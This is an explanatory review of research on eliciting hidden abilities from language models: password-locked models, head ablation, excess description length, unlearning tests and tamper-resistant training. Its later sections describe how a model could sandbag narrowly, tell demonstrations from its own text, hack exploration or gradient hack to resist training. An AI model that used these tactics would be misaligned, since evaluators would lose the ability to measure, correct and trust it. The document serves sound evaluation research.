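In 2026, Niyigaba and colleagues reported results that seem to contradict the success of fine-tuning. Their method, mentioned earlier, looks for the attention heads whose connections change most when a model underperforms. They run a model on 400 questions under honest conditions and again while it underperforms, and record the output of every head. For each pair of heads, they measure how strongly the two outputs vary together across questions:

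S = −½ Σ ln(1 − ρ²),

where each ρ is a correlation between matching patterns in the two heads' outputs, and the sum runs over several such patterns. A single correlation of 0.9 contributes 0.83, and one of 0.3 contributes only 0.05, so strong relationships dominate.

The strongest 25% of pairs of heads count as connected. An algorithm then sorts the heads into groups whose members work closely together under honest conditions. In all four models tested, heads had fewer connections within their own groups when the model underperformed. The researchers pick out the heads that lost the most of these connections.

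Switching off these heads had a large effect on models prompted to underperform. A Mistral model with 24 billion parameters rose from about 24% to 53% on MMLU, while switching off the same number of random heads left it at about 22%. In a stronger version of the method, the selected heads start switched off, and training on correct demonstrations then adjusts their outputs. The rest of the model stays fixed, so the training changes far fewer parameters than even LoRA does.

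The researchers also tried the method on locked Mistral models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released in 2025. An evaluator wouldn't have the password, so the researchers approximated honest behaviour for the comparison by starting the locked model's reply with a phrase that committed it to the correct answer and using the responses that followed. The table shows each method's accuracy in percent. The "hardened" models had extra training intended to make the lock harder to undo.

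| Method | Locked base model | Locked chat model | Hardened base model | Hardened chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Random noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Retraining selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

On the two ordinary locked models, fine-tuning all the weights did far worse than putting five solved examples in the prompt. The locked chat model scored 17.8% after fine-tuning, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it was probably still avoiding right answers. Retraining the selected heads did much better than fine-tuning all the weights on these two models, but no better overall than the five examples, which required no access to the weights.

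These figures don't show what share of the gap between locked and password scores was recovered, because Niyigaba and colleagues report neither set of scores. Le and colleagues also tested locked Mistral models from the same 2025 release. They recovered 94% of the gap in the base model and 99% in the chat model by setting activations to their unlocked values. The ability was clearly recoverable, but ordinary fine-tuning in the 2026 study mostly failed to restore it.

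### Too few demonstrations?

The multiple-choice task in the 2024 study took a few hundred demonstrations, and the locked Mistral models were also tested on multiple-choice questions. If Niyigaba and colleagues trained them on only a handful of demonstrations, that could explain the poor results.

They used four demonstrations in their main experiments on prompted models, and four, eight and sixteen in a follow-up. They don't say how many they used on the locked models. Four seems most likely, but it could have been any number up to 400, the size of the pool of MMLU questions that all the demonstrations came from.

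In the earlier hypothetical calculation, the odds favoured the weak way of answering by 1,000 to 1, and each correct letter was 1.7 times as likely under the strong way. Four correct letters would reduce those odds only to about 116 to 1, so the model would stay locked.

The follow-up on prompted models offers some support. Fine-tuning all the weights of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 on four demonstrations gave an average of 64% on MMLU, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. The average rose to 74% with sixteen demonstrations, the standard deviation fell to 2 points, and ordinary fine-tuning slightly outperformed the retrained heads. So fine-tuning was weak in that model largely because it had too few examples. But Mistral's average on MMLU was 68% with both four and sixteen demonstrations.

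A shortage of demonstrations can't be the whole explanation, though. Fine-tuning all the weights brought the hardened base model to 58%, but the ordinary locked one to only 28%. A shortage should have affected both, unless the researchers used more demonstrations on the hardened model, and nothing in their description suggests they did.

These locks also differ from the ones in 2024 because they make a model give wrong answers, whereas the earlier ones made it imitate a weaker model. The locked model should therefore give the correct letter a lower probability, and training on that letter should change the model more. If the correct letter has a probability of 15% under the locked behavior and 60% under the strong behavior, each question shifts the odds toward the strong behavior by a factor of four, and five questions are enough to overcome odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. Fine-tuning is less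 efficient than that in practice, but by this reasoning, removing such a lock should take fewer demonstrations than removing the MMLU lock of 2024.

The subject of the demonstrations may also matter. Le and colleagues describe the released Mistral models as locked on WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, but the demonstrations came from MMLU. If a model underperforms only on hazardous subjects, it may already answer MMLU's general questions normally, and training on them would correct very little, as in Oak's case. The same problem would affect the training settings, which the researchers tuned on the same MMLU questions.

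The 2026 study may have used too few demonstrations, or demonstrations from the wrong subject, so it doesn't overturn the earlier results on fine-tuning. It does show how badly fine-tuning can do under conditions an evaluator might easily face. Fine-tuning the same locked models on 4, 40 and 400 questions, once from MMLU and once from WMDP, would show which explanation is right.

On long answers, fine-tuning has so far recovered more accuracy than switching off heads. Niyigaba and colleagues also switched off selected heads in a locked mathematics model from the 2024 study, and its accuracy reached only 10.9%. In the 2024 study, fine-tuning on eight worked solutions had recovered most of the roughly 45% accuracy that the model reached with its password.

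## Does a gain after intervention prove the ability was already there?

Fine-tuning can raise a model's score by *eliciting* an ability it already has or by *teaching* it a new one. Either could produce a rise from 30% to 60%. With a password-locked model, evaluators can use the password to check whether the ability was there before fine-tuning. With an unknown model, they have only the scores before and after.

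Whether the ability was already there affects how dangerous the model is. If the model already has a harmful ability, someone with a handful of examples and little computing power may be able to bring it out. Teaching the model that ability would take suitable data and more computation, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and proposes a way to measure whether training brought out an existing ability or taught a new one.

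### Why a small intervention is better evidence

Training data can only add the information they contain. Suppose a model translates French badly, trains on one translated sentence, and then translates whole newspapers well. One sentence can't supply a vocabulary of thousands of words, so the model must already have known French. If it had trained on a million translated sentences, the same improvement would be weak evidence that it had already known French.

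The number of parameters that training changes sets a similar limit. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, about as much as two short sentences of plain text. Anything else the model needed to recover that half must have been in the weights it started with.

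*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) went further by using reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters, or 208 bits, of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The trained model scored 91% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The size of the gain is unclear because the paper gives the untrained model's score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another. The average score on six mathematics tests is more informative. It rose from 40.3% to 50.1% with 13 parameters and to 55.2% with full fine-tuning, so training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning.

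Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and only needed to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems during pretraining. In that case, some of the gain may come from memory of those problems rather than skill at mathematics. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trainable parameters.

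The size of the intervention needed also depends on the training method. Training the same 13 parameters with supervised fine-tuning brought the Qwen model to only 83% on GSM8K, and matching reinforcement learning took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger. Morris and colleagues think this is because supervised training makes the model learn every detail of the example solutions, including irrelevant ones, while a reward depends only on whether the answer is right.

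In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) compare examples, parameters and prompts by the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with access to the model's weights. The program must include, in compressed form, any training data, adapter or prompt it uses. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) brought the pretrained Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on GSM8K, although none of the pretrained models in the study scored above 29.6% without help.

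Reaching 78.4% took a program of about 1.2 million bits, roughly 275 times as long. A single gain can therefore combine eliciting and teaching. A few hundred bytes bring out most of the performance, but the last few points may require the model to learn something. These lengths are only upper bounds, since nobody can prove that a shorter program doesn't exist. So although a short program is good evidence that the ability was already there, researchers may find only a long one even when a short one exists.

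Choosing the best of many training runs also adds information, but very little. Picking one run out of 1,000 adds at most 10 bits.

### Excess description length

Counting examples is a crude way to measure how much a model has learned, because some examples tell it much more than others. Donoway and colleagues count bits instead. If a model gives the correct answer a probability p, its loss on that answer is −log₂ p bits. The loss is 2 bits at a probability of 25%, 1 bit at 50%, and 0.5 bits at about 71%. *Excess description length* (EDL) adds up how much worse the model did on each new training example than the finished model does on test examples:

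EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, L is the final model's average loss on unseen test examples, and the sum runs over all n training examples.

To see why this measures information, suppose Alice and Bob have identical copies of a model and the same list of questions, but only Alice has the answers. Alice sends Bob the answers one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits for answers the model gives higher probability. After each answer, both train their copies on it in the same way. The total length of the messages is the sum of the losses ℓᵢ. After training, sending n new answers would take nL bits. The difference is the information from the training examples that now helps the model with new questions. If the answers are random, nothing in them helps with new questions, and the expected EDL is zero.

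Two hypothetical models, A and B, both start with a loss of 2 bits and train on four examples. Model A has losses of 2.0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 bits and a final test loss of 0.5, so its EDL is 3.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Model B has losses of 2.0, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.1 bits and a final test loss of 0.8, so its EDL is 6.2 − 4 × 0.8 = 3.0 bits. Model B absorbed twice as much information but still ended with a slightly higher test loss. Model A behaves as if the first example only showed it which of its existing abilities to use.

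The pattern is clearer if we stop training after one, two, three or four examples. The table shows EDL divided by the number of examples, assuming that the test loss at each point equals the loss on the next training example.

| Training examples | Model A, bits per example | Model B, bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

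According to Donoway and colleagues, a steady fall like Model A's is typical of eliciting an ability, and an initial rise like Model B's is typical of teaching one. The rise occurs when a task has several parts that the model must learn before it can generalise. If a task depends on ten facts and each example shows one of them at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to see all ten. Until then, each new example can make the earlier ones more useful.

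One example can be enough to elicit an ability because the model may lack only a clear indication of the task. "What is 2 + 2?" could call for "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A model that can give all three answers needs only one example showing which kind to give, and can then answer thousands of similar questions.

### Does the measure work?

The companion study, *Bits That Count* (2026), tested the idea on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions, instruction following and multi-step reasoning. When a model already had the relevant knowledge, a few bits from a single example could often bring out a large share of its best performance. Teaching a model to perform at a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

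The best evidence comes from an experiment that changed what the model knew beforehand. Donoway and colleagues report that when a model was first taught a skill such as multiplication, training it on a later task that relied on that skill looked like eliciting an ability instead of teaching one. The information needed for the later task fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. The task was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the model's prior knowledge.

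An evaluator can't compare the EDL of one training run with a fixed threshold, because EDL depends on the training algorithm, the examples chosen and their order. Comparisons make sense only between models trained in the same way. If a model trains on only one example, its expected EDL equals its improvement in test loss, whatever it knew before, so EDL adds no information beyond that improvement. The theory covers only supervised fine-tuning so far.

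Learning a format can also look like eliciting an existing ability. A model that has to answer in an unfamiliar format improves quickly over the first few examples, whether or not it knows the subject. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

A lock that is hard to remove could cause the opposite mistake. Le and colleagues found that one locked model stayed inaccurate until its activations had moved most of the way to their unlocked values, and then improved sharply. Suppose such a model has losses of 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 and 0.5 bits. On the same assumption as in the table, its EDL per example is 0 after one or two examples and 1.5 bits after three. That rise looks like teaching even though the model already had the ability.

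### What could the model already do?

In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) start from what the model could produce before training. They define its *accessible support* as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a limited budget for sampling, search and training. They call further training elicitation if it makes these behaviours more likely, and creation if it adds new behaviours to the set.

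They borrow the mathematics of free energy from physics, where a system balances low energy against high entropy. For reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the original model, the best possible result is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z.

Here p₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training multiplies each original probability by a factor that depends on the reward, so an answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero.

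This can make a modest change look like a new ability. Suppose a model gives the right answer 0.1% of the time and a particular wrong answer 50% of the time, and the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0. After training, the odds of the right answer against the wrong one are 0.002 × exp(1/β). The wrong answer is still about three times as likely when β = 0.2, but the right answer is 44 times as likely when β = 0.1. The score would jump even though the original model could already produce the right answer.

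An evaluator can check whether the ability was already there by sampling the original model many times. If the model answers correctly once in 1,000 attempts on average, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of including at least one correct answer. But if a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, it will succeed on average once in 10 billion attempts. Search, tools or feedback on intermediate steps can help the model find such solutions, and Li and Liu regard this as the strongest case that reinforcement learning creates abilities. Supervised fine-tuning can also create abilities if a stronger model wrote the demonstrations.

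Unlike EDL, this account also covers reinforcement learning, but it can classify locked models differently. A strong lock may make right answers so rare without the password that no realistic number of samples contains one. Fine-tuning would then count as creating the ability, even though the password shows that it was already in the weights. If one demonstration unlocks the model, the small amount of training needed is better evidence of whether the ability was already there. Sampling is also uninformative on multiple-choice tests, because any model will eventually pick the right letter. Li and Liu offer accessible support as a diagnostic idea, with no single way to estimate it.

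### Testing on facts left out of training

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) use a control that largely rules out the possibility that training taught the model the facts it is tested on. They choose facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. Knowing when other events happened doesn't reveal whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They train the model on some of the facts and test it on the rest. If its accuracy on the rest rises well above chance, the weights must already have held those facts.

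They used this test on Llama 3 8B after applying three unlearning methods. For each subject, they retrained the model on 628 questions and tested it on 157 others. On knowledge from pretraining, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. The methods had therefore mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

That 88% is a ratio of accuracies and, unlike the recovered share, isn't corrected for guessing. For example, if the original model scores 70% after retraining and the unlearned one scores 62%, the ratio is 89%. If guessing would score 25%, the unlearned model has recovered only 37 of the 45 points above chance, or 82%.

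To check that the training itself did not teach the answers, Deeb and Roger generated random names and birth dates, which no model could know. A model that had never seen these birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2% on the rest, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. In another experiment, they taught a model such birthdays until it scored 98%, then trained it to hide some of them while still giving the others. Its accuracy on the hidden ones fell to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%, well above the score of the model that had never learned the birthdays.

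The control works only if the facts are independent of each other. Deeb and Roger removed questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, because some relied on the same information and others tested skills. They say the method doesn't suit skills such as coding, where learning to solve one problem may help with the next. The 2024 experiments that unlocked one area of mathematics by training on another are therefore weaker evidence, on their own, that the ability was already there. Their conclusion is well supported mainly because the researchers could use the password to see what the models could do.

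### Comparing with a model that lacks the ability

For skills, an evaluator can run the same training on a model known to lack the ability. If the suspect model gains 25 points and the comparison model gains 8, teaching probably accounts for about 8 of the 25 points. This works only if the two models are otherwise alike. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to adapt a copy of Olmo3-7B with random weights. It never exceeded 1.1% on GSM8K, while the pretrained version reached 67.6%. But a model with random weights can't read the questions either, so it would be a poor comparison for testing a specific skill.

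Models trained on filtered data are much better for this purpose. O'Brien and colleagues compared their 6.9-billion-parameter filtered models with an unfiltered model of the same size. They had suppressed the unfiltered model's knowledge of dual-use biology with *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's activations on hazardous text. When they fine-tuned the models on unrelated Wikipedia articles, the suppressed knowledge quickly came back, but the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology didn't change. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes a similar comparison with a model retrained from scratch without the material to be forgotten. Ideally, fine-tuning the retrained model on harmless text doesn't bring the material back, whereas an unlearned model tends to recover it.

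If the new training does cover the missing subject, a model without the knowledge will eventually learn it, so the useful comparison is how quickly each model improves. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured this in small models trained on Wikipedia. A model that had unlearned biology needed 13 million tokens of biology text to regain an ordinary model's performance. Models trained without the biology articles needed 85 to 92 million, about seven times as many.

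The difference isn't always that large. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that an unlearned model with 1.8 billion parameters needed 13 times fewer tokens than one trained with individual hazardous tokens removed, but only 1.5 times fewer than one trained with whole documents removed. The unlearned model's loss fell steeply almost at once, as in Model A, while the filtered models' loss fell more gradually, as in Model B.

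Relearning speed depends on more than what a model knows. *DETER* (2026) combined data filtering with active suppression of a subject during training. By its measure, the resulting models were more than twice as hard to fine-tune on that subject as models trained on filtered data alone. Filtering should already have kept out most of the knowledge, so the extra difficulty probably comes from the models' resistance to learning it. Slow progress in fine-tuning therefore doesn't show that the knowledge was absent, and the comparison model needs a similar training history.

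### Training on poor or false answers

Another control is to train the model on answers that are no better than its own. If its score still rises, it can't have learned the better answers from the examples. When Greenblatt and colleagues tried this on locked models, scores rose slightly on some tasks, probably because the training disturbed the lock.

A similar experiment shows why this control can mislead. O'Brien and colleagues filtered their models' training data, which kept most knowledge of hazardous biology out of the weights. They then fine-tuned the models on biology texts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had rewritten to make them false. This often raised the models' scores on hazardous biology, even though the false texts couldn't have taught them the correct facts.

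The researchers suspect that the texts made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them exploit clues in the questions. They saw something similar when they searched for changes to the activations that would raise the filtered models' scores. The changes they found worked surprisingly well on multiple-choice questions, but not when the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options. A gain that disappears in that format is more likely to reflect test-taking skill than knowledge of biology. An evaluator who trains a model on poor answers should therefore also train a comparison model on them, and use a test that is hard to pass by guessing.

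### How much should a gain change an evaluator's mind?

The value of a gain as evidence depends on how often it would occur in a model that wasn't hiding anything. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a suppressed ability. Training would raise the score by at least 10 points in 95% of models with a suppressed ability and in 30% of models without one. If the evaluator sees such a gain, the probability becomes

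(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.30) = 76%.

These numbers are invented, but a false-alarm rate of 30% is plausible, since some benign models in the auditing game gained 10 points or more. The size of a gain can also overstate how much ability was deliberately suppressed. Oak gained far more than its password accounted for, because training also repaired accidental damage.

A good control lowers the false-alarm rate. If the evaluator tests only on independent facts left out of training, perhaps 5% of models without a suppressed ability would gain 10 points. The same gain would then raise the probability of a suppressed ability from 50% to 95%. From a starting estimate of 10%, the gain would raise it to only 68% with the control and 26% without it.

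### Editing a model without task examples

Directional ablation avoids much of this problem because it adds no examples of the task. It computes the refusal direction from the model's own activations on harmful and harmless requests, without using solutions to the test problems. The intervention still isn't especially small. In a model whose activations have 5,120 dimensions, the refusal direction takes about 82,000 bits to store at 16 bits per number, almost 400 times as many as the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained.

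The evaluator has to allow for guessing. If refusals count as wrong answers, a model that refuses every four-option question scores 0%. An edit that makes it stop refusing and pick letters at random would raise its score to about 25% without revealing any knowledge. On problems that require a full written solution, guessing almost never succeeds, so nearly all of the gain is evidence of ability.

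## Does the lack of a gain prove the ability is missing?

If a model's score doesn't rise after fine-tuning, an evaluator would like to conclude that the model can't do the task. How safe that is depends on how often the same training would miss an ability that was there. In the example above, training raised the score by at least 10 points in 95% of models with a suppressed ability and in 30% of models without one. An evaluator who starts at 50% and sees no such gain should lower the probability of a suppressed ability to

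(0.5 × 0.05) ÷ (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.70) = 7%.

If the training brought out only half of suppressed abilities, the same result would lower the probability to just 42%. Experiments on locked models give some idea of the true rate, but only for abilities that researchers already know how to bring out.

### What people could do, and what the model might do

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats elicitation as a way to put an upper bound on how well a model could perform once deployed. An evaluator may want this bound for two purposes.

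One is to estimate what people could achieve with the model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it, which the post calls *human-bounding* elicitation. A red team stands in for these people, and its results put an upper limit on theirs if it is at least as capable as they are. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably larger and more skilled than all the lone terrorists who might try to misuse the model. If the team fails, the terrorists will probably fail too, even if the model has abilities that neither group can bring out. Joe Carlsmith similarly argues in *The “no sandbagging on checkable tasks” hypothesis* that deliberate underperformance matters less for misuse, because an evaluator only has to be about as good at getting results from the model as the people who might misuse it.

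Changing the weights is a useful test even if users will only write prompts, because fine-tuning nearly always matched or beat prompt-based attacks in experiments by Che and colleagues.

A bound on what people can do with a model also goes out of date as they find better methods. A developer who keeps the weights private can repeat the tests and respond, but one who has released the weights can't recall them. No red team can try everything that researchers might try on the model in later years.

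The other purpose is to estimate what the model might do by itself if something in real use triggers behaviour that never appeared in testing. Redwood Research calls this *generalization-bounding* elicitation. A red team's skill matters less here because the ability could appear without anyone working out how to unlock it, for example if the model detects that the test is over.

### The argument for a bound

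For this second purpose, concluding from a failed intervention that the ability is missing requires three premises. First, a model that underperforms on the test must also underperform on some of the training examples. Second, underperforming on those examples must raise its loss or lower its reward. Third, when it does, training must remove the underperformance on the test as well. If all three hold, the model's score after training is close to the best it can do, so a low score means low ability. Training doesn't have to be perfect if the evaluator adds a safety margin.

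Redwood Research makes a similar argument about prompting a *helpful-only* model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. A general reluctance to do harmful things would show up in many of the training tasks, so the training would probably remove it. But a model that underperformed only on a few strategically important tasks might never underperform during this general training, so the training might not remove that behavior. Unless the evaluator has good reason to rule this out, they need to train the model on the dangerous task itself.

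### One task out of ten

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that test whether a model could escape human oversight, such as colluding with another AI system or getting past a monitor that reads its reasoning. The developer trains the model on five of the tasks, picked at random, and tests it on the other five. The model does badly on collusion, one of the test tasks, and the developer concludes that the model can't collude.

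The lack of a gain doesn't prove the ability is missing if collusion is the only task on which the model underperforms. In that case, the model did its best on all five training tasks, so the training had nothing to correct. When ten tasks are split randomly in half, a single task has a 50% chance of landing in the test half. If the model underperforms on two tasks, the chance that both land there is 5/10 × 4/9, or 22%, and for three tasks it is 8%. Random selection therefore protects against widespread underperformance much better than against narrow underperformance, which is how Oak's lock on a single task survived training on other tasks in the auditing game.

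The obvious remedy is to put some problems of every type in both the training and test halves, but training may then teach the model the ability. Redwood Research gives the example of a model that misbehaves whenever its prompt mentions the year 2024. Even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to do that from examples, so success after training would show little about what the model could do before. Evaluators sometimes keep the training and test tasks apart for this reason, which brings back the risk of missing a narrow lock.

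A model that underperforms only in a narrow area does risk being noticed. A model that programs well everywhere except in safety research, where it leaves unusually many bugs, would attract attention. If it underperforms more widely to avoid this, ordinary training is more likely to correct it. The dilemma is weaker when nobody knows how good a model of a given size should be at a task, such as manipulating its own activations to fool a probe, because a low score would not stand out.

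Training and testing can also differ when the tasks are the same. In training, the model continues text that a human wrote, and in the test it continues its own. Models may be able to detect the difference, since they can usually predict fairly well what they would have written. A model could then imitate the demonstrations faithfully and still underperform when it writes its own answers. Developers could make the difference harder to detect by mixing human and model text irregularly within each demonstration. They could also watch for a growing gap between how well the model predicts good answers and how well it produces them.

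### When the model is better than its demonstrators

The training must also reward the model's best work. If it imitates demonstrations, it can't be relied on to do that beyond a certain level. By the account in Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance*,

level reached = min(level of the demonstrations, level the model can imitate).

Suppose a model that may be hiding its skill at chess is fine-tuned on a grandmaster's moves. If it still plays worse than a grandmaster, it probably couldn't play at that level before the training either. If it now plays like a grandmaster, it could have been far better all along, because the demonstrations didn't train it to play above that level. A disappointing score is therefore informative only if it is below the level of the demonstrations, since a score that matches them may reflect the demonstrators' limits. Weak demonstrations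 held back the locked models of 2024 in this way.

Demonstrators can make up for some lack of skill by taking more time. A person can spend a week on an example of something an AI agent does in five minutes, so their lack of skill may not matter until models are far ahead of people in general. But a model can surpass people at one particular skill much sooner. For example, it might recognise from the writing style who runs an anonymous account, and use that to persuade a monitor that the situation isn't a test. A human tester in a hurry is unlikely to demonstrate this.

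A model can also fail to imitate people and still be able to do the task. If evaluators train it on records of human hackers at work and it fails to break into any system, it might still have succeeded by splitting the problem up differently or making far more attempts than a person would. Redwood Research points out that on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did. Training such agents to imitate people could make them perform worse.

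Reinforcement learning avoids this problem in principle, because it rewards the result whatever the method. But it needs someone who can recognise a good result, and human graders may not be able to tell a model's best work from work that only looks good. The model also has to find a good method. A task such as hiding messages in ordinary text has so many possible methods that a search could easily miss the one the model is best at.

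### Why training might find the ability quickly

There is good reason to be optimistic that supervised training on suitable demonstrations will reveal a suppressed ability. A model that sandbags has to detect the evaluation and then answer badly on purpose. Removing this extra step lowers the loss, so Redwood Research argues that gradient descent, the algorithm that adjusts the weights, should remove it. "Do not sandbag" is also a simple rule, like "do not refuse", which models learn from very few examples.

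The argument also applies to a model that underperforms by accident, if it would do well in real use. The evaluation may differ from the real task only in small ways, such as explicitly asking the model to show a dangerous ability. Training then only has to make the model treat the evaluation like the real task. Nobody knows whether gradient descent makes that change, but the change is possible and would require little information.

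Carlsmith quotes Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, on why this pressure would be hard for a model to resist. A communist spy on the Manhattan Project could do good work for years and stay loyal to the other side, because praise from supervisors didn't rewire the spy's brain. Training, however, directly changes a model whenever a change improves its answers.

The locked models mostly support this view, since one worked solution was often enough to unlock them. But researchers built those locks, and underperformance that arises in other ways may be harder to remove. Testing several very different kinds of lock would reduce this worry, because the mechanism shouldn't matter much if the argument is right.

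### Where training could fall short

The argument assumes that the evaluator has enough demonstrations. If each one takes an expert several weeks to produce, the evaluator may have only a handful, and even a simple change to the model might require more.

Training might also never correct underperformance that is rare, because it barely raises the average loss. Suppose a model underperforms on one of 1,000 training tasks, and its loss on that task is 2 bits higher than it could be. Its average loss is then only 0.002 bits higher. This matters if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can do any of the 1,000 tasks, because the answer could depend on the one task where it underperforms.

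Some abilities might not come from gradient descent. Redwood Research imagines a model that keeps an internal memory and learns on the job by updating it. Developers might train it to learn over days and find that it can also learn over a month. They couldn't easily train it on month-long tasks, because the standard training method for such models works badly on very long sequences. If the model hid this ability, fine-tuning might fail to bring it out.

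Experiments with locked models can't settle that case. Researchers have to see an ability before they lock it, so that they know how well the model can perform. They therefore can't build this test for the abilities that are hardest to bring out.

### Could a model resist the training?

The test could fail more directly if the model interferes with its own training. In reinforcement learning, the model could do this by never trying the actions that would earn a reward. Carlsmith's example is a computer that shows a blue banana on its screen only if someone has hacked it. The evaluators can check whether the banana appears, but they don't know how to hack the computer. If the model makes only failed attempts, the evaluators have no success to reward, and they can't demonstrate a correct attempt themselves.

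The same difficulty arose in 2024 with locked models that were too poor at mathematics to find good solutions. It also arose in *Exploration Hacking*, where some models trained to underperform resisted reinforcement learning but not supervised training on good examples.

Evaluators who can't perform a task themselves may still be able to suggest a method and check that the model follows it. They can also start with supervised training on imperfect examples. Carlsmith adds that a model would have to guess which tasks people can already demonstrate. If it underperforms on one of those, supervised training could change it in ways it wanted to avoid. That risk might discourage underperformance, but the effect would depend on the model's uncertainty, and evaluators would have to predict how it weighs the odds.

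In supervised training the evaluator chooses the answers, so a model can't hide an ability by refusing to explore. It would have to influence how the training changes its weights, which is called *gradient hacking*. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher quoted by Redwood Research, describes one way this might work. The model regularly checks whether its goal is intact and fails badly at the task if it isn't. Gradient descent estimates the effect of changing each weight while the others stay the same, so any change to the goal seems to make the model worse.

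As a simplified example, suppose the loss is now 1. Changing only the goal would raise it to 5, removing only the check would leave it at 1, and doing both would lower it to 0. Neither change helps by itself, so training might never find the combination. But real training adjusts all the weights a little at every step, and it would probably remove the check as soon as the check began to cause failures. The trick therefore depends on the check never causing failures during training.

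Hubinger regards gradient hacking as the main threat to evaluations that fine-tune a model on examples like those in the test. But he thinks gradient hacking would be very difficult, because the model would need to predict how changes to its weights would affect its reasoning. He expects such evaluations to stay reliable until models are well beyond human ability, unless a model can edit its weights or store commitments in a database. Redwood Research is more worried about the more ordinary failures described above, and suggests adding noise to the weights or training only parts of the model as possible defences.

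There is no convincing experimental evidence of gradient hacking. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues indirectly that current models are unlikely to be capable of it. Developers with full control over the weights, the data and the training algorithm have tried to make models resist fine-tuning. A model can influence its training only through its activations and outputs. If several hundred steps of fine-tuning can undo the developers' best attempts, a model of roughly human intelligence is unlikely to do better.

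The argument is reasonable but limited, because developers usually add their protection after the main training, while a model might develop a hidden goal earlier, when it could become more deeply embedded. Developers' methods may also improve.

### When the developer has built in resistance

*Tamper-resistant* training is meant to keep a safeguard in place after someone fine-tunes the model. It is a much better documented cause of missing gains than gradient hacking. One method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), first suppresses the model's hazardous knowledge, then simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the weights so that the suppression survives them. TAR's developers reported that the safeguard withstood up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning.

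In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated three of the developers' own fine-tuning runs on a TAR model. They ran each one five times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. The developers had reported that two of these runs left the model's score on WMDP-Bio near chance and that the third raised it to about 45%. In the repeats, the best of the five runs in every group scored above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

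Luck alone can produce a false negative. If a run has a 30% chance of recovering an ability, a single run misses it 70% of the time, five runs all miss it 17% of the time, and ten all miss it 3% of the time. An evaluator who reports the average of several runs would also understate the best result.

In the unsuccessful runs, the loss jumped during the first few steps because the updates were extremely large, and Qi and colleagues suspect that this damaged the model. A run with a steadier start recovered most of the knowledge. So if the loss jumps suddenly, the lack of a gain is probably better evidence of a failed training run than of a missing ability.

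The knowledge had also remained in the weights. Fine-tuning largely restored the score, even though it used text that TAR's developers had chosen as safe to keep, which shouldn't have supplied the missing facts. An earlier TAR model scored about 25% on the standard test but, without any further training, scored above 45% when the researchers put the questions in its usual chat format and graded its full written answers.

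Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, found that a single training setting could make a similar difference. A Llama model protected with TAR started at 29% on WMDP-Bio. With one value of the setting, it reached only 31% after 510 steps. With each of the other four values, it passed 60%, three times in fewer than 80 steps and once after about 126. An evaluator who tried only the first value would have seen almost no gain, even after far more training than the other runs needed.

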